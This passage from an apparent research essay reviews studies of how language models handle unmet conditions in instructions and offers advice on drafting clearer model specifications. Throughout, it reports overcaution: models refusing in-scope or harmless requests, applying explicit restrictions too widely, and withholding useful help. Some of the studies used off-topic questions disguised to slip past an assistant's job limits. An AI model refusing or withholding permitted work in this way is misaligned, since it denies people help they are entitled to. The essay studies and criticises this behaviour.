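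Belardinelli and colleagues also tested whether the same errors affect decisions. In one variant, the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the prompt states that the relevant information is complete, the model should deny Service F's request. In such cases, five of the six models asked for more information between 21% and 46% of the time. These needless questions would annoy an operator, but they usually do less harm than wrongful refusals.

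Another variant split the information between one source that was complete on certain subjects and one that was not. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated an omission from the incomplete source as a "no" in 30% of the cases where it should have left the question open. This is an unlicensed negative inference, which the model never made in the partly closed questions with a single source. Tracking which source was complete seems to have caused the mistake. The other five models more often made the opposite mistake, treating an omission from the complete source as "unknown".

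In the last variant, the declaration changed during the conversation. At first nothing was declared complete, then everything was, and then only a shorter list of subjects. In half of the 100 conversations, the shorter list still covered the question, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these, Mistral Small in 79%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in only 4%. Some models apparently treated the narrower declaration as withdrawing the earlier one entirely.

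In all these variants the models only named an action. They did not use tools or deploy software, so the results show which action a model would name, not how it would behave over a long task.

### When nobody names a reading

NAF-Bench, the test in Bao and colleagues' paper, includes prompts that don't specify how to treat what the rules fail to establish. The test concentrates on rules that refer to each other in a circle. Suppose Ann comes to the party if Ben doesn't, and Ben comes if Ann doesn't. If nothing else would bring either of them, exactly one will come, but the rules don't settle which. Under one formal reading, the answer to whether Ann comes is "yes" because she comes in at least one consistent outcome. Under another it is "no" because there is a consistent outcome in which she doesn't come, and under a third it is undefined.

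Bao and colleagues generated 120 puzzles, three-quarters of them with circles of this kind, and used logic software to find the right answer under each reading. When the prompt didn't specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers to all 120. They gave a definite answer only if at least one outcome was consistent and all consistent outcomes agreed. Under that policy, somebody certainly comes, but it is impossible to tell whether Ann does.

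When the prompt named a reading, both models answered every puzzle correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect but sometimes answered "false" instead of "undefined". Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. In more than half of cases, they changed their answer when the same rules appeared in a different order.

This is good news for anyone who wants to state a reading explicitly, at least with the strongest models. The shared default is less informative about ordinary instructions, because the readings differ only when the rules are circular. Otherwise, they all treat a conclusion as false if the rules don't establish it. NAF-Bench therefore doesn't show whether a model assumes that a plain "if" leaves other cases open.

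### How a model checks a condition

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) examined the internal computations of three small open models as they followed the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat." They wanted to know whether the models first work out if the condition is true and then choose a word, or do both at once, which a correct answer alone does not reveal.

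A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, each of which passes an internal state (a long list of numbers) to the next. Researchers can copy the state at one layer from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes. But a true condition normally goes with "dog" and a false one with "cat", so a changed answer doesn't show whether the copied state represented the condition or the word.

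Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the two by swapping the words in the rule:

1. With the original rule and the number 8, the condition is true and the answer is "dog".
2. With the swapped rule ("output cat, otherwise dog") and the number 8, the condition is still true but the answer is "cat".
3. The researchers copy the state from the swapped run into the original run. If the answer stays "dog", the state at that layer represents the condition. If it becomes "cat", the state represents the word.

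In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying the state at layer 22 left the answer unchanged, but copying it at layer 23 changed the answer 99% of the time. The model had therefore evaluated the condition before it selected a word. The researchers repeated the test with all three models in six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met a strict criterion they had set in advance, while the other narrowly missed it.

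They found no equally general mechanism for choosing the branch. An adjustment to the model's internal state that reliably swapped "dog" and "cat" did almost nothing when the rule used "fox" and "owl". In the one model where they tested this, the same adjustment still worked for "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it seems tied to the particular answer words.

All of these rules, including a version with three outputs and versions with words like "block" and "allow", specify what to output when the condition is false. The study therefore does not test what models do when a rule leaves that case out. Researchers could adapt its setup to test this by deleting "otherwise output cat" and checking whether the internal signal for "false" then makes "dog" less likely than it would be with no rule. A model could evaluate the condition perfectly and still treat the missing branch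 as a prohibition, because that interpretation comes after the evaluation.

### Assistants with a limited job

Businesses often give a model a narrow job through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's messages. The prompt may describe an assistant that answers questions about payroll and include no instruction about other topics. If the model then refuses to answer a question about prehistory, it is drawing a negative inference from the description of its job.

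Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models 21 such jobs, including booking medical appointments and recommending restaurants, and then asked them 3,351 unrelated exam questions, both plainly and in disguise. For example, one fractions exercise was disguised as part of a compliance audit of a customer's transaction. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

| Model | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
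|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 63% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 4% |

These figures don't show that some models fail to infer what a limited job excludes, because the full system prompts expressly forbid unrelated content and supply a sentence for declining such requests. A model that answered anyway either disobeyed a stated prohibition or failed to recognise the question as unrelated.

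One of Lei and colleagues' additional experiments comes closer to testing inference. They divided each prompt into eight parts and added the parts one at a time. The published prompts begin with a description, followed by the assistant's main role, a list of allowed behaviour and, fourth, a list of forbidden behaviour. The table shows how often five models refused the plain off-topic questions at different stages.

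| Model | Opening only | With main role | With allowed behaviour | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 89% | 97% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 44% | 46% | 50% | 84% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 30% | 38% | 35% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 20% | 20% | 71% |

Adding the list of allowed behaviour changed the refusal rates of Phi-4, Qwen-3 and Llama 3.3 by no more than about four percentage points, and Qwen-3's rate fell. A reader who applied *expressio unius* would take such a list to exclude everything else and would refuse more often after seeing it. The models' refusal rates were low enough to rise much further, and they did rise sharply once the prompt contained explicit prohibitions and instructions to stay within the job.

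Mistral and Gemma refused most off-topic questions when given only the opening. Some of these refusals may reflect inference from the job description, but some openings already contain limits. For example, the appointment assistant's opening confines it "strictly" to administration and scheduling. It is also debatable whether refusing was right, since the opening doesn't indicate what the employer wants. An employer might not mind if the payroll assistant answers an occasional question about prehistory.

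The same experiment shows that stricter instructions can make a model answer fewer of the questions that are within its job. Mistral answered 91% of these questions when given only the opening of the prompt and 72% when given all of it. Lei and colleagues call the effect of longer prompts on such questions marginal, which is fair for Llama 3.3 (it fell from 99.5% to 96%) but not for Mistral.

A proposed remedy had a similar side effect in some models. After each question, the researchers added a reminder to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama 3.3 then refused 85% of the disguised questions instead of 4%, and still answered nearly all the questions within its job. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 57% of the questions within its job, down from 97%. The affected models seem to have applied a real limit too widely, withholding help that their instructions expressly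 allowed. They cannot have been drawing a negative inference from an unmet condition, since the questions were on the permitted subject.

### Tests that count withholding as correct

Other researchers have measured what models do when a reason for acting is absent, but they treat acting as the mistake. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give timely reminders without being asked. In one conversation, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi and much later says they have arrived, at which point a good assistant would mention the cello. In the control conversations, the danger has passed, for example because the user has already restored a security setting, and the model should not give a reminder.

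With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.2 gave the reminder in 98% of the basic conversations that called for one, but withheld it in only 44% of the controls, where there was no danger. The older GPT-4o gave the reminder less often when it was called for (63%) and withheld it more often in the controls (83%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that models that are good at reminding have learned to give reminders whether or not they are needed.

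The scoring in *Learning When Skills Work* (2026) builds in the biconditional reading even more clearly. In the paper's method, model-based agents learn behaviours together with the conditions for using them. A case counts as correct if the agent performs the behaviour when the condition is true and withholds it when the condition is false. This scoring may suit a simulated science task in which the wrong action spoils the experiment, but it would penalise a customer-service agent for sending a helpful link that no rule forbade.

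Neither test can detect whether a model withholds too much when the condition is false. A model that did nothing in those cases would get full marks, even if it did so because it misread "if" as "only if".

### Turning permissions into prohibitions

The closest evidence on the reverse error concerns how people and models write rules. Organisations control access to their files with policies such as "The author of an item can read it." Some systems add a list of requests that the software must always refuse, which someone has to compile from the policy. Anyone who turns that policy into "refuse everyone who is not the author" has drawn the negative inference from a permission. A doctor who needs the file could not then open it, even if another rule gives doctors access.

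Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, compared such lists with every possible request under five public policies. One author wrote 48 refusals from the policies' prose, and 25 of them did not come from a sentence that stated a restriction. Most of these 25 came from reading "X can" as "only X can", or from treating one sufficient condition for access as necessary. Thirteen of the 25 would have blocked requests that the policy grants.

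Three Claude models did the same task without seeing the formal rules or the author's work. Of their 113 refusals, 109 came from sentences containing "only", "except" or "unless", so at most four could have come from reading a plain permission as exclusive. This suggests that the models seldom drew the inference, but the comparison with people is weak because it includes only one person, who already knew the results of the audit. The instructions also called for sentences that read as categorical prohibitions, which steers a careful reader away from plain permissions.

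Much more often, the models made the mistake of applying an explicit restriction to requests that another rule allowed. One policy states that only the sales department can send, view or search invoices, but a later rule lets auditors read them. All three models wrote a refusal that would have stopped auditors from doing so. Of the 109 refusals based on explicit restrictions, 63 blocked something the policy allows, nearly always under a different rule. On the two policies that contained such restrictions, the models' unchecked lists would have refused between 16% and 78% of the requests that should have succeeded.

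In this audit, the harm came from giving a real "only" too wide a scope, and imagining an "only" that was not there contributed very little to the models' errors. But the audit measured what models write when asked for a list of prohibitions. A model that reads "can" correctly in that task might still hold back when it has to decide whether to act.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how often a model withholds something harmless and useful because an instruction tied it to a condition that was not met. There is therefore little or no direct evidence on whether this mistake is common or rare.

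An experiment could measure what models do when an instruction's condition is not met, with fairly little effort. If the instruction were "If the customer asks for a refund, link to the refund policy," the researchers would need four kinds of customer to tell whether a model treats the link as forbidden or as pointless.

| | The link would help | The link would not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks for a refund** | Wants their money back for a broken kettle | Wants their money back and has the policy open |
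| **Does not ask for a refund** | Asks, before buying, how long they would have to change their mind | Asks when the shop opens |

The customer who is thinking of buying a kettle is the important case, because the instruction's condition is not met, nothing forbids the link, and the link would answer the question. Customers who do ask for a refund are still necessary, because without them a model that ignored the instruction altogether would seem to be reading it literally.

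Each model would see the same customers under several wordings:

- no instruction about linking
- "If the customer asks for a refund, link to the refund policy."
- the same sentence, followed by "Otherwise, link to it whenever that would help."
- "Link to the refund policy only if the customer asks for a refund."
- "You may link to the refund policy if the customer asks for a refund."

Every prompt, including the one with no instruction, would have to give the policy's web address. Otherwise the instruction might increase the number of links just by telling the model that the policy exists, and that increase could hide a negative inference.

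The researchers would then count how often the model sends the link to the customer who is thinking of buying. Suppose it does so 80% of the time with no instruction, 50% with the plain "if" and 5% with "only if". The plain "if" lowers the rate by 30 points and "only if" lowers it by 75, so the plain "if" has 40% of the effect of "only if" (30 ÷ 75). A score near zero would mean that the model reads "if" as leaving the case open, and a score near 100% would mean that it reads "if" as "only if". The permission might well score higher than the duty, since a conditional permission gives readers more reason to infer a prohibition.

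The researchers would need about 290 independent conversations for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. They would need many instructions on different subjects, because if they repeated one conversation 290 times, a single odd phrase could produce the whole effect. People who had not seen the instructions should judge whether Y would help in each case. Giving the same conversations to human customer-service workers would show whether models withhold more than people do.

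A lower count would still not show why the model didn't send the link. It might have read the instruction as forbidding the link, or only as not requiring it, and so judged it not worth sending. The researchers could give fresh copies of the model the same prompt and customer and ask whether the instruction allows the link. If most copies answer yes but the model still rarely sends the link, reading the instruction as a ban is probably not the cause.

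## Writing behavioural specifications so that "if" is not read as "only if"

A behavioural specification describes how a language model should act. It may be a few lines in a company's system prompt or a long public document such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Whatever models tend to assume when a condition is not met, the writer can often make assumptions unnecessary by stating what should happen in that case.

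### Conditions in OpenAI's Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) combined instructions with short sample conversations and labelled the model's replies as compliant or as violations. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version "philosophically and practically similar" to the previous one but with many edited lines. The older rules are therefore a better guide to OpenAI's approach than to its current wording.

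The table shows five conditional rules from the October 2025 version. The last two are instructions from a developer (a business that builds on OpenAI's models) in the sample conversations.

| Rule | If the condition is false | How a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| If live video shows something that could soon cause serious injury, the model should speak up. | It should stay quiet. | A further rule and an example |
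| If the user signs off, the model should reply in kind. | It should not try to end the conversation. | A separate prohibition |
| Clarifying questions are "encouraged if and only if the assistant is in an interactive setting". | It should carry out the request despite any ambiguity. | "Only if", then a rule for other settings |
| "You are allowed to share the information from (1) if they ask." | It must not volunteer the information. | A general ban on revealing the developer's message |
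| "If the user asks a question about recent news, use the browsing tool." | Unclear | The instruction doesn't settle it |

The rule about live video is a conditional duty with the forbidden reading, meaning that the model must not act when the condition is unmet. In OpenAI's example, a user leaves a pan on a lit stove and steps out of view. The model violates the rule by warning the user at this point or by staying silent once black smoke comes from the pan. Without the example, a reader of the "if" sentence might think that an early warning was unnecessary but harmless.

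The browsing instruction also has an example. The user asks for a friendlier version of a written introduction, and the model says it won't use the browsing tool because the request isn't about recent news. This is a violation because the model mentions an instruction that the user can't see. Browsing wouldn't have helped with this task, so the example doesn't show whether the instruction allows browsing for other requests that aren't about recent news.

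Suppose the user had asked for the population of Paraguay, which is not a question about news. Elsewhere in the same document, a reply to that question that looks the number up is compliant, and one that relies on an older census is a violation. A model that read the developer's "if" as "only if" would probably give the outdated number.

OpenAI's ranking of instructions offers a partial answer. Context can implicitly override the weakest defaults, which OpenAI calls guidelines. For example, a user who asks for realistic pirate talk has implicitly allowed swearing. Only explicit instructions can override other defaults, such as avoiding factual errors. A negative inference is at most an implicit instruction, so it should never override these defaults. The model could still avoid factual errors without browsing, by warning that its figure may be out of date, but it should not state an old figure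 with confidence.

The 2025 document also sometimes treats requests that a developer didn't mention as disallowed. In one example, the developer describes an agent for a recipe app that gives "recipes and culinary advice". When a user asks for sports news, the compliant response is to decline, because the request violates "the spirit of the developer's instructions". In another, the developer describes a car salesbot "authorized to offer deals on cars in the catalog", and the bot should refuse to sell a car for a dollar.

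The refusal to sell is easier to justify than the refusal to talk about sports. A salesbot's only power to make deals comes from the company, so authorising it to make some deals also sets the limits of that power. Nobody needs special authority to talk about sports, and the recipe company might not mind. The sports example also avoids the difficult cases, such as a user who wants to get turmeric out of a tablecloth.

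### Defaults for cases that no rule mentions

For questions and requests for information, OpenAI adopted something close to "what is not forbidden is permitted". The model should "never refuse a request unless" the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking of instructions, requires it. OpenAI also describes its section on limits as "a currently comprehensive snapshot" of when a model should hold back, so the model can normally discuss any topic the section doesn't mention.

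For actions, the default is closer to the reverse. A model must keep to the scope it has agreed with the user, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest, and should ask before taking a step that goes beyond what the request clearly implies. This resembles the different defaults for private people and officials. Actions need the stricter default because some, such as deleting a file, may be impossible to undo, whereas an unwanted paragraph only wastes a few seconds.

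The same "if" can therefore need different treatment in two rules. "If the customer asks for a refund, link to the refund policy" should normally allow other links, because an extra link does little harm, whereas "If the customer asks for a refund, pay it" should not allow other payments.

When a user pastes in an error message without any instruction, OpenAI expects the model to infer that the user wants help with it. The 2026 revision of the Model Spec puts more weight on this kind of inference. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

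OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company aims to list all the high-level policies that matter for testing a model, but not every internal distinction. A reader who finds no general policy on a subject can reasonably conclude that there isn't one, but cannot draw the same conclusion about a missing detail. Within its fixed rules, the 2025 version of the Model Spec also "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to OpenAI's system messages, developers and users, so it follows the silent reading and names in advance who decides the open cases.

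### Six ways to make the reading explicit

The table applies six practices to invented instructions for a shop's customer-service model.

| Practice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| State what happens otherwise | If the order is late, apologise. | If the order is late, apologise. Otherwise, apologise if something else has gone wrong. |
| Write "only if" when you mean it | You may offer a discount if the order is late. | You may offer a discount only if the order is late. |
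| Give the reason | If the customer is upset, keep your reply short. | If the customer is upset, keep your reply short, so that they can see at once what you will do. |
| Say whether a list is complete | Call a colleague if the customer mentions an injury or a lawsuit. | Call a colleague if the customer mentions an injury or a lawsuit. These are examples. Do the same for anything else you can't resolve. |
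| Show a case where X is false and Y is right | If the customer asks where a parcel is, send the tracking link. | Add: "Example: A customer wants to change the delivery address, which they can do on the tracking page. Send the link." |
| Test cases where X is false | If the customer asks for the manual, send it. | Send the manual if the customer asks for it or if it would answer their question. |

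Researchers have tested some of these practices more than others, and mostly by asking people or models what follows from a text.

"Otherwise" clauses come from legal drafting. The experiment on New York's plain-language law did not measure whether such a clause stops a reader from withholding something useful, and neither did the tests in which models were given instructions for treating missing information.

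When an act is optional, "you are not required to" is a safer phrase than "you are allowed not to", which more of the models in Ozeki and colleagues' tests took as a ban. Unlike most drafting advice, this rests on a direct measurement in models, although those models are no longer current and the test sentences had no "if".

There is better evidence for writing "only if". People in Cariani and Rips's experiments reliably inferred exclusion when a speaker added that there was no other way. The system-prompt experiment by Lei and colleagues points in the same direction, because explicit limits affected three of the five models much more than a list of allowed behaviour did.

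A model may apply the "only" too widely, as the Claude models did in the audit of access policies. A writer who uses "only if" should therefore put the exceptions beside it, or at least mention that they exist.

The case for giving reasons rests on argument. A reader who knows the purpose of a rule has less to guess, as with the command to shout when a white panther appears. OpenAI gives a reason for its rule that a model may translate or summarise restricted material the user has supplied. It explains that the user already has the material, so translating it adds little risk. A reader could infer from this that the permission doesn't cover material the user has merely named, which OpenAI also states separately.

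Belardinelli and colleagues tested statements about completeness in ClosureBench, where several models still answered "unknown" when such a statement made the answer "no". OpenAI's 2025 document has a clear statement of this kind. After allowing models to transform restricted material, it adds that there are "no other 'contextual' exceptions". It is less clear about sensitive material such as gore, which "may only be generated under specific circumstances". The word "only" shows that the exceptions are limited, but the list of circumstances is introduced by "e.g.", so it doesn't contain them all.

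Evidence from both people and models supports using examples. In Byrne's experiment, one sentence about another reason for going to the library almost eliminated the negative inference. Worked examples helped GPT-4o with obligations but made two smaller models less accurate, so it is worth checking their effect on the model that will use the specification.

An example helps only if the two readings give different answers. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the 2026 Model Spec have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations favour the same reply, so the reader doesn't learn which one matters in a hard case. The browsing example has this problem when it is used to show what to do if a condition isn't met.

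OpenAI's 2025 document also includes an example that avoids this problem. A developer asks for the code of a web form "with no markdown formatting", and the model should return only the code. OpenAI notes that without that phrase, the good and bad replies would swap. Changing only that condition shows readers what it does.

Developers routinely test their drafts, although no study appears to have measured how much testing improves conditional rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios, published by OpenAI, as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI also uses the scenarios to check whether models interpret the document as intended.

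A small team can do something similar without special software. Two people read the rule separately and write down what the model should do in several cases where the condition is false. If they disagree, the rule needs another sentence. If they agree but the model does something else, the writers can try a clearer wording or an example. Some of the cases should be ones where the act named in the rule would still be useful, since a model that withholds it too often will pass every test where it is pointless.

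### Two rules redrafted

A common kind of instruction ties a useful act to a request:

> If the user asks for sources, give them.

The writer probably doesn't mean that the model should hide its sources from everyone else. A fuller version would be:

> If the user asks for sources, give them, and tell the user about any claim you cannot find a source for. If the user does not ask, give sources anyway when they would probably want to check what you said. Statistics and recent events are examples, not a complete list. In all other cases you are not required to give sources, but you may. The purpose is to let people check your answers for themselves.
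>
> Example: A user asks how many people live in Paraguay. Give the number and link to the page it came from.
>
> Example: A user asks for a birthday poem. You are not required to give sources.

The rule now covers every case. The example about Paraguay shows that a request is not the only reason to give sources, and the poem should discourage the model from adding links to everything. The clause about missing sources is there because a model told simply to "give them" may produce something even when it has found nothing. The writer of a specification for a model that cannot search the web would have to change the first example.

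Permissions need more thought, because the forbidden reading is more natural. Consider this instruction for a medical assistant:

> If the user is a clinician, you may give doses for prescription drugs.

The writer may want to keep doses from everyone else, or may only want to reassure the model that it can speak frankly to professionals. Under the silent reading, the default applies to other users. In OpenAI's 2025 document, the default is to give medical information but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give, and developers can change that default. Under the "only if" reading, the model might refuse to discuss doses with a patient at all.

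If the writer wants to restrict doses to clinicians, the rule could be:

> You may recommend a dose of a prescription drug only if the user has signed in with a clinician's account. For anyone else, explain what the drug does and what affects the dose, and suggest asking a pharmacist for the number.
>
> There are only two exceptions. You may explain a dose that a doctor has already prescribed, and in an emergency you should tell anyone how to get help.
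>
> The limit exists because clinicians can check a dose against the patient's records. Before recommending a dose, ask the clinician for any missing information that affects it, such as the patient's weight.
>
> Example: A carer asks what "twice daily" means on a bottle. Explain it.

If the writer wants no such restriction, a shorter rule is enough:

> You may tell anyone the usual doses of prescription drugs. If the user is a clinician, you may leave out explanations of basic terms. For anyone else, include them and suggest checking with a pharmacist before taking or changing a dose.

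Under the shorter rule, being a clinician affects only how the model explains the answer. The table compares all three versions on cases a writer might use as tests.

| Case | Original | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse with a clinician's account asks for a starting dose | May answer | May answer, after asking for any missing information | May give the usual dose |
| A carer asks what the label on a bottle means | Unclear | May explain | May explain |
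| A carer asks for the usual dose of a drug | Unclear | Refer to a pharmacist | May answer |
| A user claims to be a doctor but has not signed in | Depends on whether the model believes it | Treat like anyone else | May answer |

In the fourth case, the original condition depends on who the user is, which the model usually can't check. The restricted version replaces it with a condition the model can check. This problem is unrelated to reading "if" as "only if", but testing the draft also exposes it.

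The restricted rule also shows why a writer should not just add "only" to a permission. Writing "only if the user is a clinician" would have settled the carer's question about the usual dose, but it could also have stopped the model from explaining a label. Meeting the condition also should not be enough, because a clinician's account does not make it safe to recommend a dose for a patient whose weight nobody has mentioned.

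### What the extra words cost

The redrafted sources rule has about 110 words instead of 8, and the restricted clinician rule has about 120 instead of 13. A specification with a hundred conditionals would become very long if every rule grew that much.

The best evidence on whether length matters comes from coding agents, which read a file of project instructions when they start work. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used such a file to tell Claude models to begin every function they wrote or changed with a particular comment. McMillan varied the rest of the file to make its total length 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines. Other versions moved the instruction within the file, spread the surrounding material over several files, or added a second file that contradicted the instruction. The study covered 1,650 sessions and about 16,000 functions.

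None of these changes had a detectable effect on how often the agent added the comment. For file length, the data favoured no effect over an effect by at least ten to one. The study had a 70% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between file lengths, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The task mattered more, and compliance differed by 26 percentage points between two of the coding jobs. The odds of compliance also tended to fall during a session, by about 5.6% for each additional function the agent wrote. This fall was uneven and varied with the task, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis.

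This is reassuring about adding a few dozen lines, but less so about adding exceptions. The instruction applied to every function, and McMillan notes that the test does not capture conditional logic. The extra lines were ordinary project information, which the agent could ignore while writing the comment. An "otherwise" clause changes what the agent has to do, so a file full of such clauses might be harder to follow than an equally long file of background facts.

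Longer instructions can also cause problems that a compliance test misses. McMillan cites ETH Zurich research in which instruction files tended to reduce coding agents' success at their tasks and raised the cost of running them by over 20%. In Lei and colleagues' experiment, Mistral answered fewer in-scope questions with the full system prompt than with only its opening. So it makes sense to expand a rule when a mistake about the unmet condition would matter, and to keep other rules short.

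Many "otherwise" clauses contain a prohibition, and prohibitions can fail too. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as the name of France's capital. Rana told the model to answer with a single word other than the obvious one, and collected 16 answers to each prompt, or 40,000 in all.

How often the model broke the ban depended on what it would have answered without it:

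| Chance of using the word without a ban | How often the model used it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 5% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

People sometimes warn that naming a forbidden thing puts it into a model's "mind", and Rana found some support for this. The ban made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of the prompts where it failed, compared with 13% of those where it worked. More often, when the ban failed, it had made the word less likely, but not by enough.

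The experiment was a severe test because a model limited to one word has few good alternatives to the obvious answer. It also tested only one small model, and it banned words, whereas specifications usually ban acts. Still, it suggests that a prohibition is least reliable when the writer most needs it, which is when the model is strongly inclined to do the forbidden thing.

A positive instruction may work better than a prohibition. Instead of "Otherwise, do not apologise", the writer could put "Otherwise, go straight to the answer". Rana suggests avoiding the forbidden word in this way, but the experiment only compared a ban with no ban, so the benefit is untested. The problem hardly matters for clauses such as "you are not required to give sources", because a model that gives sources anyway has broken no rule.

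### Principles instead of conditionals

Another way to avoid the negative inference is to write fewer conditionals. A specification could replace the whole sources rule with "Help people check your claims", which has no "if" that could be read as "only if".

A principle often replaces a narrow condition with the reason behind it. "If the user asks for sources, give them" is risky if a model reads it as "only if", because asking is just one sign that a user wants to check a claim. "Give sources when the user would want to check a claim" can safely be read as "only when", because a user who would not want to check loses little if the model leaves the sources out. Writers can therefore look for a condition that would still give acceptable results if a model treated it as the only one.

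OpenAI moved partly towards principles in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Model Spec drops most of the rules about style. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that some rules existed only because models were not capable enough to work out the right behaviour themselves. For example, it had once advised models to show their working before answering difficult problems, which they now learn to do in training.

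But the same document makes a strong case against relying on principles alone. Greater intelligence may help a model predict what users want, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one person's freedom against another's safety. If the only rule is "be helpful and safe", the model sets the boundary, and people have no text to criticise or change. Specific rules also make a model behave more consistently across similar requests. This matters particularly because the model has only the conversation to go on, which often doesn't show who the user is or what other safeguards exist.

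In the clinician example, an instruction to "be careful with medical information" would leave unclear whether the model may tell a carer the usual dose of a drug. Two sensible doctors might disagree about this, so a hospital that has made a decision should write it down.

There is very little evidence on which style leads models to refuse fewer harmless requests. In small, informal tests of safety prompts, the better style varied between models. Even a clear result would not show which style prevents negative inferences, because a model can refuse a harmless request for many other reasons, such as a word in it that sounds dangerous.

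The argument for principles is strongest when the act takes little effort and is often useful, as with giving links and sources, because nobody could list all the occasions for it. Acts that are hard to undo or need someone's authority, such as payments and prescriptions, give the strongest reason for explicit conditions. A single rule can use both. Under the redrafted sources rule, the model always gives sources to anyone who asks, and uses its judgment about who else would want them.
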